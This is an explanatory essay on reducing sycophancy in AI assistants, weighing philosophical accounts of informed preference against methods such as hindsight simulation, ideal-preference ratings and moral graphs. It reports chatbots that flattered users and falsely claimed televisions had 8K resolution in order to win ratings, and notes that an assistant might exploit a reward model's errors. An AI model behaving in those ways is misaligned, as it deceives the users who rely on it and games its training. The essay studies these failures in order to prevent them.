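A rule against flattery can also make an assistant colder. This can happen even if the rule allows warmth, because the judge that applies it makes mistakes. The low ratings for Naveed and Fain's objective assistant suggest that users would dislike a colder assistant.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 warm replies are flattering and the rest deserve their warmth. An AI judge catches 90% of the flattering replies but also wrongly flags 20% of the others. It penalises

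$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 70 = 27 + 14 = 41$$

replies, and about a third of these (14 of the 41) were honest. If the judge hardly ever flags a cool reply, the assistant can avoid nearly all the penalties by never being warm.

Developers can reduce this error by giving the judge pairs of replies that are equally warm and differ only in candour. Warmth then appears as often in the good replies as in the bad ones, so the judge cannot use it as a sign of flattery. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user shares a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. Both replies praise its vivid detail, but only the acceptable one mentions that it lacks the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. In another example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him. The acceptable reply is sympathetic but says that nobody can predict her response, while the unacceptable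 one assures him that she will forgive him.

The October 2026 revision may have weakened this side of the Spec. According to Mowshowitz, it cut or reduced guidance on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which OpenAI classed as style. He considers that a mistake because they are more than style. The new Spec still includes care among its five values. Newsroom America summarises care as attending to people's circumstances, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work, and an assistant could probably do all of this without being warm. A developer who trains on such a document should check whether the assistant has become less warm as well as less flattering.

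### The business plan under a written rule

Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, reply A fails because it praises the plan without mentioning the loss on each subscriber. Reply B passes. A third reply that praises the idea and explains the repair costs, similar to the acceptable reply to the haiku, also passes and would probably please the woman more than reply B. The rule therefore suits her if she has not noticed the flaw, and she had accepted the rule in general terms before she received any praise.

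If she has already fixed the flaw and wants encouragement before her pitch, a judge who sees only the old draft will still prefer reply B. She can solve this by telling the assistant about the new figures or by asking only for encouragement. The click on reply A reflected the same wish, but nobody could have inferred that from the click.

Disapproval of flattery is no reason to choose reply B if it gets her figures wrong. A judge who went by tone would favour reply B for its bluntness, so the rubric should require the judge to check the sums first. If repairs cost 16 pounds a month rather than 26, each subscriber brings in 4 pounds after repairs, and the praise in reply A may be deserved.

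Her stated disapproval is thus most useful for deciding which faults a judge should look for. The judge also needs facts about the plan to tell whether a reply has the fault, and facts about her to tell whether she would mind. Under the October 2026 Spec, when she has not told the assistant enough, it should consider how she might respond if given relevant information or a chance to think. To reward an assistant for doing that well, a developer needs some estimate of what she would conclude.

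## Training on what people would want after reflection

To estimate what the woman would conclude, a developer needs a definition of good reflection. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, mostly as theories of what is good for a person. Philosophers call them full-information accounts because they are based on what someone would want if she knew all the relevant facts.

An example from *On the limits of idealized values* shows the appeal of using what people would want after reflection. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about the puppy in the same way. His current wants are therefore a poor guide to what matters to him.

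### Four accounts of a better-informed person

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi separates a person's actual preferences, which appear in her choices and statements, from her informed preferences, which she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. A man with pneumonia may ask for a drug that does nothing for his type of infection, but his informed preference is for the drug that works. In earlier work, Harsanyi called such preferences "true" and also required that the person reason carefully and be in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

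On this account, the woman's click on reply A reflects a mistaken preference if she would have chosen differently had she known about the repair bill. But Harsanyi also disregards preferences that people profess because it is fashionable to do so, even if they have convinced themselves that the preferences are real. He would ignore her dislike of flattery too if she professed it only for that reason.

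Informed people can still want different things. Harsanyi says most terminally ill patients would presumably choose to keep taking strong painkillers, but Freud refused them in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly. Two users who know exactly how praise affects them could likewise disagree about whether they want it.

Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) describes more specifically how facts have to reach a person's desires. In a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they could make a difference, without anyone telling her what to value. Brandt calls a desire rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades. The woman might picture a stack of repair invoices each time she felt like asking for praise. If she still wanted praise after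 all these reminders, Brandt would call her desire rational, even if her friends thought her vain.

Both accounts have trouble with advice. A woman who already knows about the repair bill learns nothing from reply B, so she might as well enjoy reply A. The reply she would choose if she were informed can therefore be the wrong one for a woman who doesn't know about the bill. Philosophers call this the conditional fallacy, because the imagined condition changes the thing in question.

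*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Peter Railton designed his account to avoid this. He imagines a version of the person, her counterpart, who has complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and reasons without error. The counterpart says what she would want the actual person to want if she were in that person's position, rather than what she wants for herself. The woman's counterpart would want her to read about the repair costs. The counterpart would also know how the woman takes criticism, so if blunt replies make the woman close the app, the counterpart might prefer the warm and candid third reply to reply B.

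In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis defined our values more generally as whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions for judging. By valuing, he meant wanting to want something, much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. His ideal condition was to imagine the alternatives as fully as possible. The woman would imagine a year with a flattering assistant, including the day she discovers her losses, and a year with a candid one, including some gloomy evenings. She might still enjoy praise afterwards but wish she didn't want it.

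Lewis also asked who "we" are in his definition, which matters for a reward model that serves millions of people. If some users would come to value candour and others encouragement, a single score can't reflect both preferences.

### Why correct a person's desires at all?

All these accounts assume that what is good for a person depends on what she wants. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) recounts David Enoch's question of why anyone who believes this should correct her wants. Enoch compares the correction to cleaning a watch, which makes sense because there is a correct time that a dirty watch may fail to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, cleaning it could not make it more accurate. Similarly, if wanting praise is what makes praise good for the woman, reflection has nothing to correct.

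Sobel replies that people can misunderstand what they are choosing. To find someone's favourite ice cream, a careful tester would vary the order of the flavours and have the person cleanse their palate between them, so that toothpaste doesn't affect the first taste. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which flavour they should like. Likewise, a developer can correct the woman's beliefs about where reply A would lead her without first deciding that she should prefer reply B.

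This is a good argument for giving her facts, but a weaker one for making her calm. On Sobel's reasoning, calm and time matter only if they help her understand her options better, which they often do. But an hour before her pitch, she may understand how much she needs encouragement better if she is nervous than if she is relaxed.

### Whether one mind could know enough

In the mid-1990s, Connie Rosati and David Sobel argued that nobody could be fully informed in the way these accounts require. To compare two lives, a person must know what each is like from the inside, and some lives require different personalities. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, contrasts comparing lives with tasting liquorice and peach ice cream, which leaves the taster's preferences unchanged. Someone deciding whether to become attentive and sympathetic or to live in "resolute obtuseness" is choosing what sort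 of person to be. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

Sobel considered letting the person live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next. But she would have to recover all the memories at the end to compare the lives, and she would then judge every life with one set of sensibilities.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also suggests a more modest requirement, that a person should know everything she is capable of knowing. This is enough for the business plan, because the woman can understand the repair bill without a new personality. Rosati's objection is stronger against a developer who wants to know whether the woman would be better off as someone who no longer cared about praise.

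Rosati also argued that a person might not care what her informed counterpart wants for her. In Norlin's illustration, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves it would like her to. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals should count as part of what motivates her. Someone who already hopes to depend less on praise has a reason of her own to listen to a counterpart who has managed it.

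### The same facts in different words

David Velleman raised a different problem for Brandt in 1988. People take in facts through words, numbers or images, and the same fact can move them differently depending on the form. The woman could see the repair costs as a row in a spreadsheet or as a photograph of a hallway full of broken bicycles. Both are accurate. Brandt asked for vivid reminders, but a fact can be presented vividly in many ways, so somebody has to choose one.

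A developer could respond by accepting only verdicts that stay the same under every accurate presentation. The verdict on the repair bill would probably pass, since she would want to know about the bill however she learned of it. But the more strictly the developer applies this test, the more pairs of replies will have no verdict.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden make a related criticism of economists who try to uncover people's true preferences by removing their errors. They argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. A cafeteria customer who wants whichever dessert is at the front of the counter may have no false beliefs and make no mistake in logic. Removing errors would then leave her choice just as dependent on how the desserts are arranged.

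Harsanyi could answer that his theory never needed a hidden agent, since he calls informed preferences theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. That is fair, but the construct still has to determine which option a person prefers, and the customer's informed preference between cake and fruit isn't fixed unless somebody decides where to put the cake.

### Two orders of reflection

Even a person who reasons well may be able to reach more than one reasonable conclusion. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the example of a man whose fully informed self converts to a religion, which the facts permit but do not require. The informed self wants the actual man to convert too. Shemmer argues that it would be unreasonable for the actual man to convert just because his informed self wants him to.

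The woman could face the same difficulty over something more ordinary. Suppose she has fixed her figures and is deciding how the assistant should respond to her early drafts. It could be encouraging and mention only serious flaws, or be critical and list every weakness. One relevant memory is of two banks rejecting applications that she had sent too early because friends praised them. Another is of dropping a plan for a repair café years ago after an adviser criticised it in detail, then seeing somebody else make the same idea work.

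The memory she considers first affects how she interprets the other. If she starts with the banks, she becomes cautious, and the café looks like a risk she was lucky to avoid. If she starts with the café, she resolves not to let critics discourage her again, and the rejections look like a normal part of starting a business. In the table, positive numbers favour the critical assistant and negative numbers favour the encouraging one.

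| Order of reflection | Effect of first memory | Effect of second memory | Total | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, then café | +3 | −1 | +2 | Critical assistant |
| Café, then banks | −2 | +1 | −1 | Encouraging assistant |

The rater considers the same true facts in both sequences. Unlike raters with no settled preference, she would hold a firm opinion at the end of either one.

Varying the order, as the ice-cream tester does, would not give an undistorted result here, because the first memory changes what the woman cares about when she reaches the second. Toothpaste, by contrast, distorts a taste that the person could have experienced without it. Since both of the woman's results are distorted, neither can be used to correct the other. More reflection might bring the two sequences together or make her surer of whichever answer she had reached.

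A reward model still needs a label for each pair of replies. Suppose a developer has an AI model simulate her reflection 100 times and puts the banks first in 75 of the runs. The critical reply wins 75% of the time, which gives it a lead of 1.10 under the Bradley-Terry formula. With 50 runs in each order, the lead would be zero, as if she didn't mind which reply she got. Both numbers come from how many runs the developer assigned to each order, so neither measures how strongly she prefers a reply. The developer could leave out the pair, but the assistant would still answer her next draft in a style learned from other examples.

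### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea of an informed preference to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and had become more like the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, a person wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, but guesses wrongly and picks the empty one. Yudkowsky says that the person's volition is for the box with the diamond.

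He also described three ways extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* means the result is unpredictable, *muddle* means the person's wishes contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. The repair bill scores low on all three. The choice between an encouraging and a critical assistant has a lot of spread, because the result depends on where reflection happens to start.

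In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they don't. Holding back makes sense for an AI deciding whether to intervene in the world, but it is less useful to an assistant asked for feedback, because the assistant has to say something. The wishes humanity shares also may not be a guide to what a particular person wants, such as a woman asking for feedback an hour before her pitch.

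### Anthropic's test for reliance

Anthropic makes a more limited appeal to reflection in a document that guides the training of its assistant, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so relying on Claude is fine unless she has said that she wants to improve her own skills. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other support too.

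To apply this test, Claude has to infer what a person would endorse from what they have said and what is reasonable in the context. It doesn't have to simulate a fully informed mind. Askell and colleagues warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If the woman has said she wants to learn to judge her own plans, Claude has good evidence that she wouldn't endorse relying on Claude to judge every one. The test gives little guidance when she hasn't said anything about what she wants.

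Training on what people would want after reflection could also conflict with user feedback. Users gave Claude above-average ratings when they risked handing personal decisions over to it. The reflection test would allow this for users with a lasting wish to defer to Claude, but not for those who would regret it on reflection.

For flattery, Askell and colleagues rely more on honesty. They rule out white lies, and they count selective emphasis as deception if it creates a false impression. Their definition of deception also depends on reflection, since it covers creating false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if she understood what was happening. Reply A fails if the woman has missed the flaw, because she would be unlikely to agree to be misled about losing money. If she has already fixed it, the praise may not mislead her. A user can also ask for feedback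 without diplomatic softening.

Askell and colleagues suggest in the document that when Claude doesn't know which kind of user it has, it should imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Suppose 1,000 people paste in this business plan, and 900 of them have missed the flaw. A reply that explains the repair costs in two sentences and then praises what deserves praise could save the 900 from a serious loss, and would take the other 100 only a few extra seconds to read. A developer can label that reply as the best one without knowing which woman wrote the prompt.

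### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop using preferences as the target, whether or not people have reflected on them. They argue that a general assistant can't be aligned with preferences, because preferences change over time and vary with context. They propose that developers instead train it to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

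Professions already work roughly like this. A bookkeeper who notices that every subscriber loses the business money will tell her client, whether or not she thinks the client would be grateful on reflection. A rater could judge reply A the same way, by asking whether a good adviser would have left out the repair costs. The answer doesn't depend on the order in which the client thinks about her past.

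Role standards can also protect other people. A tenant with full information may still want to post fake reviews of his landlord. Harsanyi had to add a separate rule to exclude malicious preferences from those society should satisfy.

However, the right standard depends on the role. A coach may say only encouraging things before a pitch, but an auditor may not, so the woman or the developer has to decide which one the assistant should resemble. People can also agree on bad standards. Doctors once commonly hid cancer diagnoses from patients and considered this good practice. And since a developer can't negotiate with every user, it may have to estimate what people would agree to under fair conditions. That is another guess about hypothetical people, though a rule for all users is easier to publish and criticise than a prediction about one user.

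In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) show that researchers seldom confront these choices. They examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They warn that this can reduce complex, culturally dependent ideas to a choice between two options. The papers date from 2016 to 2024 and all cite at least one of four influential works, so they may not represent the newest research.

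Smart and colleagues also argue that as developers replace human raters with AI judges and synthetic data, people may lose ways to contest the values that go into a model. This risk is especially high when the AI judge predicts what people would want after reflection. If it can predict what the woman would conclude, a developer may see no need to ask her, and she will have no chance to say that the prediction is wrong.

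### The charge of paternalism

In 1958, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claimed to know what people's "real" selves wanted could ignore or oppress people in the name of those selves. A developer who labels reply B as the one the woman would want after reflection makes the same kind of claim. She can't easily refute it, because it is about a version of her that doesn't exist.

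Harsanyi's defence is that the woman's own preferences remain the final test, so no expert can impose a different idea of the good life on her. If she would choose praise knowing all the facts, she should have it. In principle, this separates his view from ordinary paternalism. But the developer has to predict what she would choose, and a company that earns money from longer conversations might be biased towards predicting that users would endorse them.

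Amanda Askell, a philosopher and lead author of Claude's constitution, thinks people's attitudes to this overlap a good deal. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), she says that we like people to look out for us "without being paternalistic", and that telling someone something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them. Likewise, under the constitution, Claude may express concern about a risky personal venture but should respect that the decision belongs to the user. Reply B is compatible with this because the woman learns about the repair bill and can still sign the lease.

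Training raises a further problem even if each reply is respectful, because it makes some replies common and others rare, and the woman sees only the one she gets. If a developer has decided that users like her would, on reflection, reject encouragement, she may never find out that the assistant could have offered it.

Shemmer suggests that advice from an informed self should be justifiable, at least in principle, to the actual person or to somebody she has good reason to trust. Otherwise, he argues, it is an imposition rather than advice. The woman's accountant could check the repair figures in a few minutes and see why a developer preferred reply B. But no developer could show the accountant why the woman should think about the banks before the café. The developer can therefore label the pair about the repair bill on her behalf, but should let her choose between an encouraging and a critical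 assistant. She may choose badly, but she can change the setting later.

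## Ways to collect a more considered judgement

A developer could ask the woman again once she knows more, or ask her a better question the first time, and so wouldn't have to guess everything she would conclude after reflection. Researchers have tried several versions of this, mostly with shopping, news and social media rather than feedback on people's own work.

### Rating a reply after seeing the consequences

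When the woman clicks on reply A, she is partly predicting that her business will do well, and the praise she has just read makes her more optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ordinary RLHF therefore rewards an assistant for raising people's expectations. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, asks for a judgement only after the consequences are known. Real consequences can take months and hurt people, so the method simulates them:

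1. A simulated customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. He asks a chatbot about three products whose details only the chatbot can see.
2. He buys one of them or none.
3. A world model, which is an AI model that predicts what happens next, tells him whether the product has the feature.
4. An AI evaluator compares two such episodes and picks the better one. That choice becomes the preference data.

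The chatbot can influence what the customer buys, but its sales talk can't change what the world model shows, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

Llama 3.1 70B acted as the evaluator and the world model, and the researchers trained smaller chatbots on 10,000 comparisons per task. When the evaluator judged each conversation before learning the outcome, satisfaction rose during training while customers made worse and worse purchases. One chatbot trained this way said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the evaluator learned the outcome before judging, satisfaction and the quality of purchases rose together.

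The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. In the table, utility is −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

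| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have found the two chatbots about equally good. The immediate ratings were also more informative when the chatbot was honest. They correlated with the quality of people's purchases only for the chatbot trained on hindsight.

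People tested only the finished chatbots, since an AI evaluator had supplied all the training judgements. The task was also unusually easy to check, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, whereas the success of a bicycle business depends on customers, competitors and the weather. If the world model underestimated repair costs, training would not penalise flattering replies, even though the assistant had not caused the error.

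Hindsight also corrects mistaken expectations more directly than it corrects a taste for praise. On a standard sycophancy test where lower is better, training on hindsight judgements reduced the score only from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate judgements raised it to 0.700.

### Asking what people would ideally choose

Someone who recognises flattery and still gives in to it already has the facts, so we may need to ask her a different question. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to.

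The researchers trained one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones, so they didn't need to ask every later user about both. The models' only inputs were people's answers about how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now and to save it for later. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants answered these simpler questions and were recommended one of ten other articles. One group got the article they were predicted to most want to read, another got the one they were predicted to ideally read, and a third got a random one.

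The table covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the two models disagreed about which article to recommend. Every row except the first and last uses a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Recommendation based on actual preferences | Recommendation based on ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it over a random article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
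| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A developer who trained on clicks would choose the left-hand column, although people said they would pay more for the service in the right-hand column. The ideal recommendations were more often about topics like personal finance than stories like a celebrity paternity scandal.

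Following people's ideals may require little sacrifice. When the researchers simulated recommendations for people in the first study, the article recommended to match their ideals scored about 15 points higher than the other article on the 100-point ideal scale and only about 4 points lower on the actual scale.

However, Khambatta and colleagues had everyone read the recommended article, including those who had not chosen it. Outside an experiment, people could skip the article and get no benefit from it. The researchers did not check whether readers of the finance tips saved any money, and feeling better off may partly be satisfaction at having read something respectable. They also picked the ten articles because people's actual and ideal preferences for them tended to differ, so these preferences may differ less for ordinary news.

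To use this method for an assistant, a developer could show some raters two replies and ask which they want and which they would ideally want. A model could then learn to predict the second answer from ordinary clicks. This would help if the woman knew that reply A was flattery and wished she could resist it. If she had not noticed the loss on each subscriber, she would probably choose reply A in answer to both questions.

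Asking people for their preferences has a more general limit. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people often know that they prefer something without knowing how they reached that judgement. It recommends using stated preferences to supplement behavioural data such as clicks and likes.

### Ranking by what people say they want to see

People's stated wishes can also contain biases that a developer would not want to reinforce. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied the algorithm Twitter (now X) used to rank tweets by how likely people were to reply, share or linger.

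In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users, the ten that the algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user saw their own two sets mixed in random order, and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24). Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer. Yet participants valued its choices only slightly more overall (0.06), and they placed less value on the political tweets it chose than on the recent ones (by 0.18).

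The researchers then simulated an alternative to the algorithm's selection. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user didn't and 0 if the user was indifferent, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones the algorithm chose.

But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side decreased while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so users who had seemed to want less hostility were largely avoiding hostility towards their own side.

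The side effect may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome civil tweets from opponents if there were more to choose from. They also tried favouring the less hostile tweet when a user valued two equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

An assistant could develop a similar bias if its developer asked users whether they wanted more replies like the one they had just read. It might stop complimenting the woman's business plan because she says she dislikes the compliments, but keep agreeing with her politics because she enjoys that. The tie-break suggests that the developer could correct this by following her answer when she has a clear preference and applying a rule against unearned agreement when she doesn't.

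### Asking for the value behind a choice

When the woman says she wants less flattery, the developer doesn't learn what she wants instead. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed an interview to find out. They define a value as something a person attends to when choosing and cares about for more than its usefulness. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open, which is only useful, and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, which expresses a value.

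The researchers tested the method on 500 Americans, who each picked one of three difficult messages to an assistant. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A GPT-4 chatbot asked participants what the assistant should consider in its answer. If they gave a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves or about people they admired. It then wrote a "values card", a short list of what the person would pay attention to, and the person could edit it. In the end, 97% of participants had a card.

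To compare the values, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who had moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. When most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers then used PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, to find the leading value for each context. A value ranks higher if people consider it wiser than other highly ranked values.

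For feedback on business plans, the graph might contain an arrow from "give people confidence" to "give people confidence that will survive a look at the accounts". An annotator or AI judge could score replies by how well they follow the second value. Reply A would fail, and a warm reply that mentioned the repair costs would pass. Scoring replies this way keeps what people like about encouragement, which a rule against flattery might remove.

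Participants generally liked the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. But when the paper appeared, the researchers had not yet tested an assistant trained on a moral graph, so these figures don't show whether its replies would be better. Klingefjord and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4's stories could sway the votes. They had told GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. To measure the effect, a researcher could show another group a story in which someone makes the reverse change. If majorities approved of both changes, the votes would mainly reflect how well the stories were told.

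All three researchers also helped lead *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which argues more broadly for richer records of what people care about. It shares the objection that rankings leave out people's reasons, but also criticises written rules, which usually don't explain how their terms relate to one another. For example, an assistant told to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without the answers.

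Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record what a value is about, why it matters and what would count as an improvement on it. Such a model could help distinguish someone who has reconsidered her dislike of flattery for good reasons from someone who has been worn down by a year of praise. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

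They also point out that, even with ordinary comparisons, a developer can't ask about every possible pair of options and so needs some idea of which values matter before choosing the questions. If raters never see a candid reply next to an encouraging one, their choices can't show how much they value candour.

### Return visits and the burden on users

A developer could also look at less impulsive behaviour, without asking people anything. In the two-selves model, impulse prolongs a session, but the reflective self decides whether to start one. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) builds on this distinction by using a temporal point process, a statistical model of when events occur, to infer from people's return visits how useful they found earlier recommendations.

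For the woman, the reward would depend on whether she came back with her next plan, rather than on how many messages she sent about this one. Khambatta and colleagues' results offer some support, since people clicked less on ideal recommendations but were slightly more inclined to use the service again. However, this was an intention, not an actual visit. People also return out of habit, and the users who found Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic assistant helpful for all three weeks would probably have returned too.

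Users who understand how the system learns can try to teach it, by ignoring replies they enjoy but don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculated how far ahead someone would have to think for this to be worthwhile. In his model, an algorithm tries to maximise engagement. The user can refuse a tempting item, which gives up its benefit now but shows the algorithm that she wants something else. When most other users go along with the tempting items, she will refuse only if

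$$\text{replies she looks ahead} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

Here r_b is what a candid reply is worth to her on reflection, and r_a is what a flattering one is worth. If these values are 5 and 4, refusing a flattering reply loses her 4 points now and gains her 1 point on every later reply. She breaks even after four later replies, so counting the present one, she has to look more than five replies ahead. If flattery is worth 4.5, she has to look more than ten ahead, because the harm is smaller and she gains less by correcting it. Users who don't look far enough ahead keep getting replies that hold their attention.

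A small button that means "I don't want more of this" makes the task easier, even though pressing it takes some effort. With the button, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{r_b - (k\,r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a}$$

where c is the cost of pressing the button, and k is how long candid replies hold her attention as a fraction of how long flattering ones do. If k is 0.5 and c is 0.5, the threshold in the first example falls from 5 to 3.5. Because she can use the button to object, she no longer has to refuse every flattering reply.

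Shirali did not test any of this on real users. The model assumes that the user knows how much each kind of reply is worth to her and that the algorithm has accurate information about her strategy. The woman may not know how much flattery harms her or that her clicks train anything. A button is still an easy improvement, because it lets her object to a reply while enjoying it.

### Four questions about one business plan

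None of these methods collects the woman's choice, her principle and her later judgement together. A study could do so in four steps:

1. **A blind choice.** She pastes in her plan, reads replies A and B in random order, and picks one or says she has no preference. Nobody has mentioned flattery. The last option matters because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, adding "don't know" to a survey can change the results dramatically.
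2. **A stated principle.** She answers questions about what she wants from her own assistant, with flattery as one topic among several. Half the participants do this a week before the choice and half a week after it, so that the researcher can measure any effect of the order.
3. **A judgement after seeing the conflict.** If she chose reply A but objects to flattery, the researcher shows her both answers, the sentence of praise, and the repair costs that reply A left out. She can keep her choice, change it, revise her principle, or ask for a different reply, and she gives a reason. Other participants just look at the replies again, which shows how many people change their minds without a prompt.
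4. **A judgement after the outcome.** Once she has traded for six months, she reports her subscribers and costs. She then says which reply she would have preferred that day, given what anyone could have known at the time.

The last question is worded to reduce the role of luck, since reply A doesn't become bad advice if a rival opens next door and ruins her. The delay should also suit the decision. Some Claude users regretted a message almost as soon as they had sent it, so a day would be long enough for them.

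Suppose that she says she objects to flattery. Her other answers could then form these patterns:

| Blind choice | Third step | After the outcome | What the answers suggest | Preferred reply for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | She had missed the flattery or the loss, and her principle was a good guide | B |
| A | A | A | She endorses this praise, perhaps because she had already fixed the flaw | A |
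| A | A | B | The praise still influenced her at the third step, or she later learned something important | B |
| A | B | A | She switched to seem consistent, or reply B was wrong | A, if her figures confirm it |
| B | B | B | Her principle and her choice agree | B |
| B | B | A | She trusted reply B for its bluntness, but it had misread her figures | A |

If she keeps reply A at the third step and withdraws her principle, she may have stated it too broadly, or she may never have meant it. Her reason should help the researcher tell which. If she says "I'd fixed the repair costs last week", she is limiting the principle to plans with unsolved problems, but if she says "I suppose I just like compliments", she is abandoning it.

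The patterns are only clues. Someone who chooses A three times may endorse the praise, or may still be defending her first choice. The conflict could also look different if the researcher presented it differently, as when the order of her memories determined which assistant she wanted.

Since she reads both replies, the study also can't show what would have happened if she had seen only the praise. A researcher could find out by hiding reply B from half the participants, but that would mean letting some of them sign a lease without hearing about the loss. A simulation like the one Liang and colleagues used would be a safer way to estimate the effect.

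### What the design would cost

Suppose 1,000 people with similar plans take part, and 550 choose reply A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A leads by 0.20 points. Of the people who chose A, 320 object to flattery, and half of those would prefer reply B after the outcome. If nobody else changed their mind, A would have 390 supporters and B would have 610. B would then lead by 0.45 points, and the new labels would reverse the direction of training.

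But the developer might not see the whole change, because many participants will be hard to reach six months later. People whose businesses are struggling may be the least willing to reply. If half of those who still prefer A respond but only 30% of those who now prefer B do, the researcher hears from 80 people who prefer A and 48 who prefer B, and B's apparent lead falls to 0.28. With only 128 responses, the share who switched also has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Paying people to respond would help, as would asking some of them after one month and three months.

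If the first three steps took 15 minutes per person, about as long as the moral graph interview, 1,000 people would need 250 hours. Raters who spent a minute on each ordinary comparison could make 15,000 of them in that time. A developer therefore couldn't replace all of their preference data this way. They could use the study to train a model that predicts considered judgements from ordinary clicks, much as Khambatta and colleagues predicted ideal preferences from simpler answers. The assistant might learn to exploit that model's errors, so the developer would have to repeat the study with new replies as the assistant changed.

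They would also need new participants each time. Once the woman has seen her dislike of flattery next to her choice of it, she will probably watch for praise in the next pair of replies, so her choice will no longer be blind. She would also have to let the developer keep her business plan for six months and then ask her how much money she has lost, and she may well refuse.
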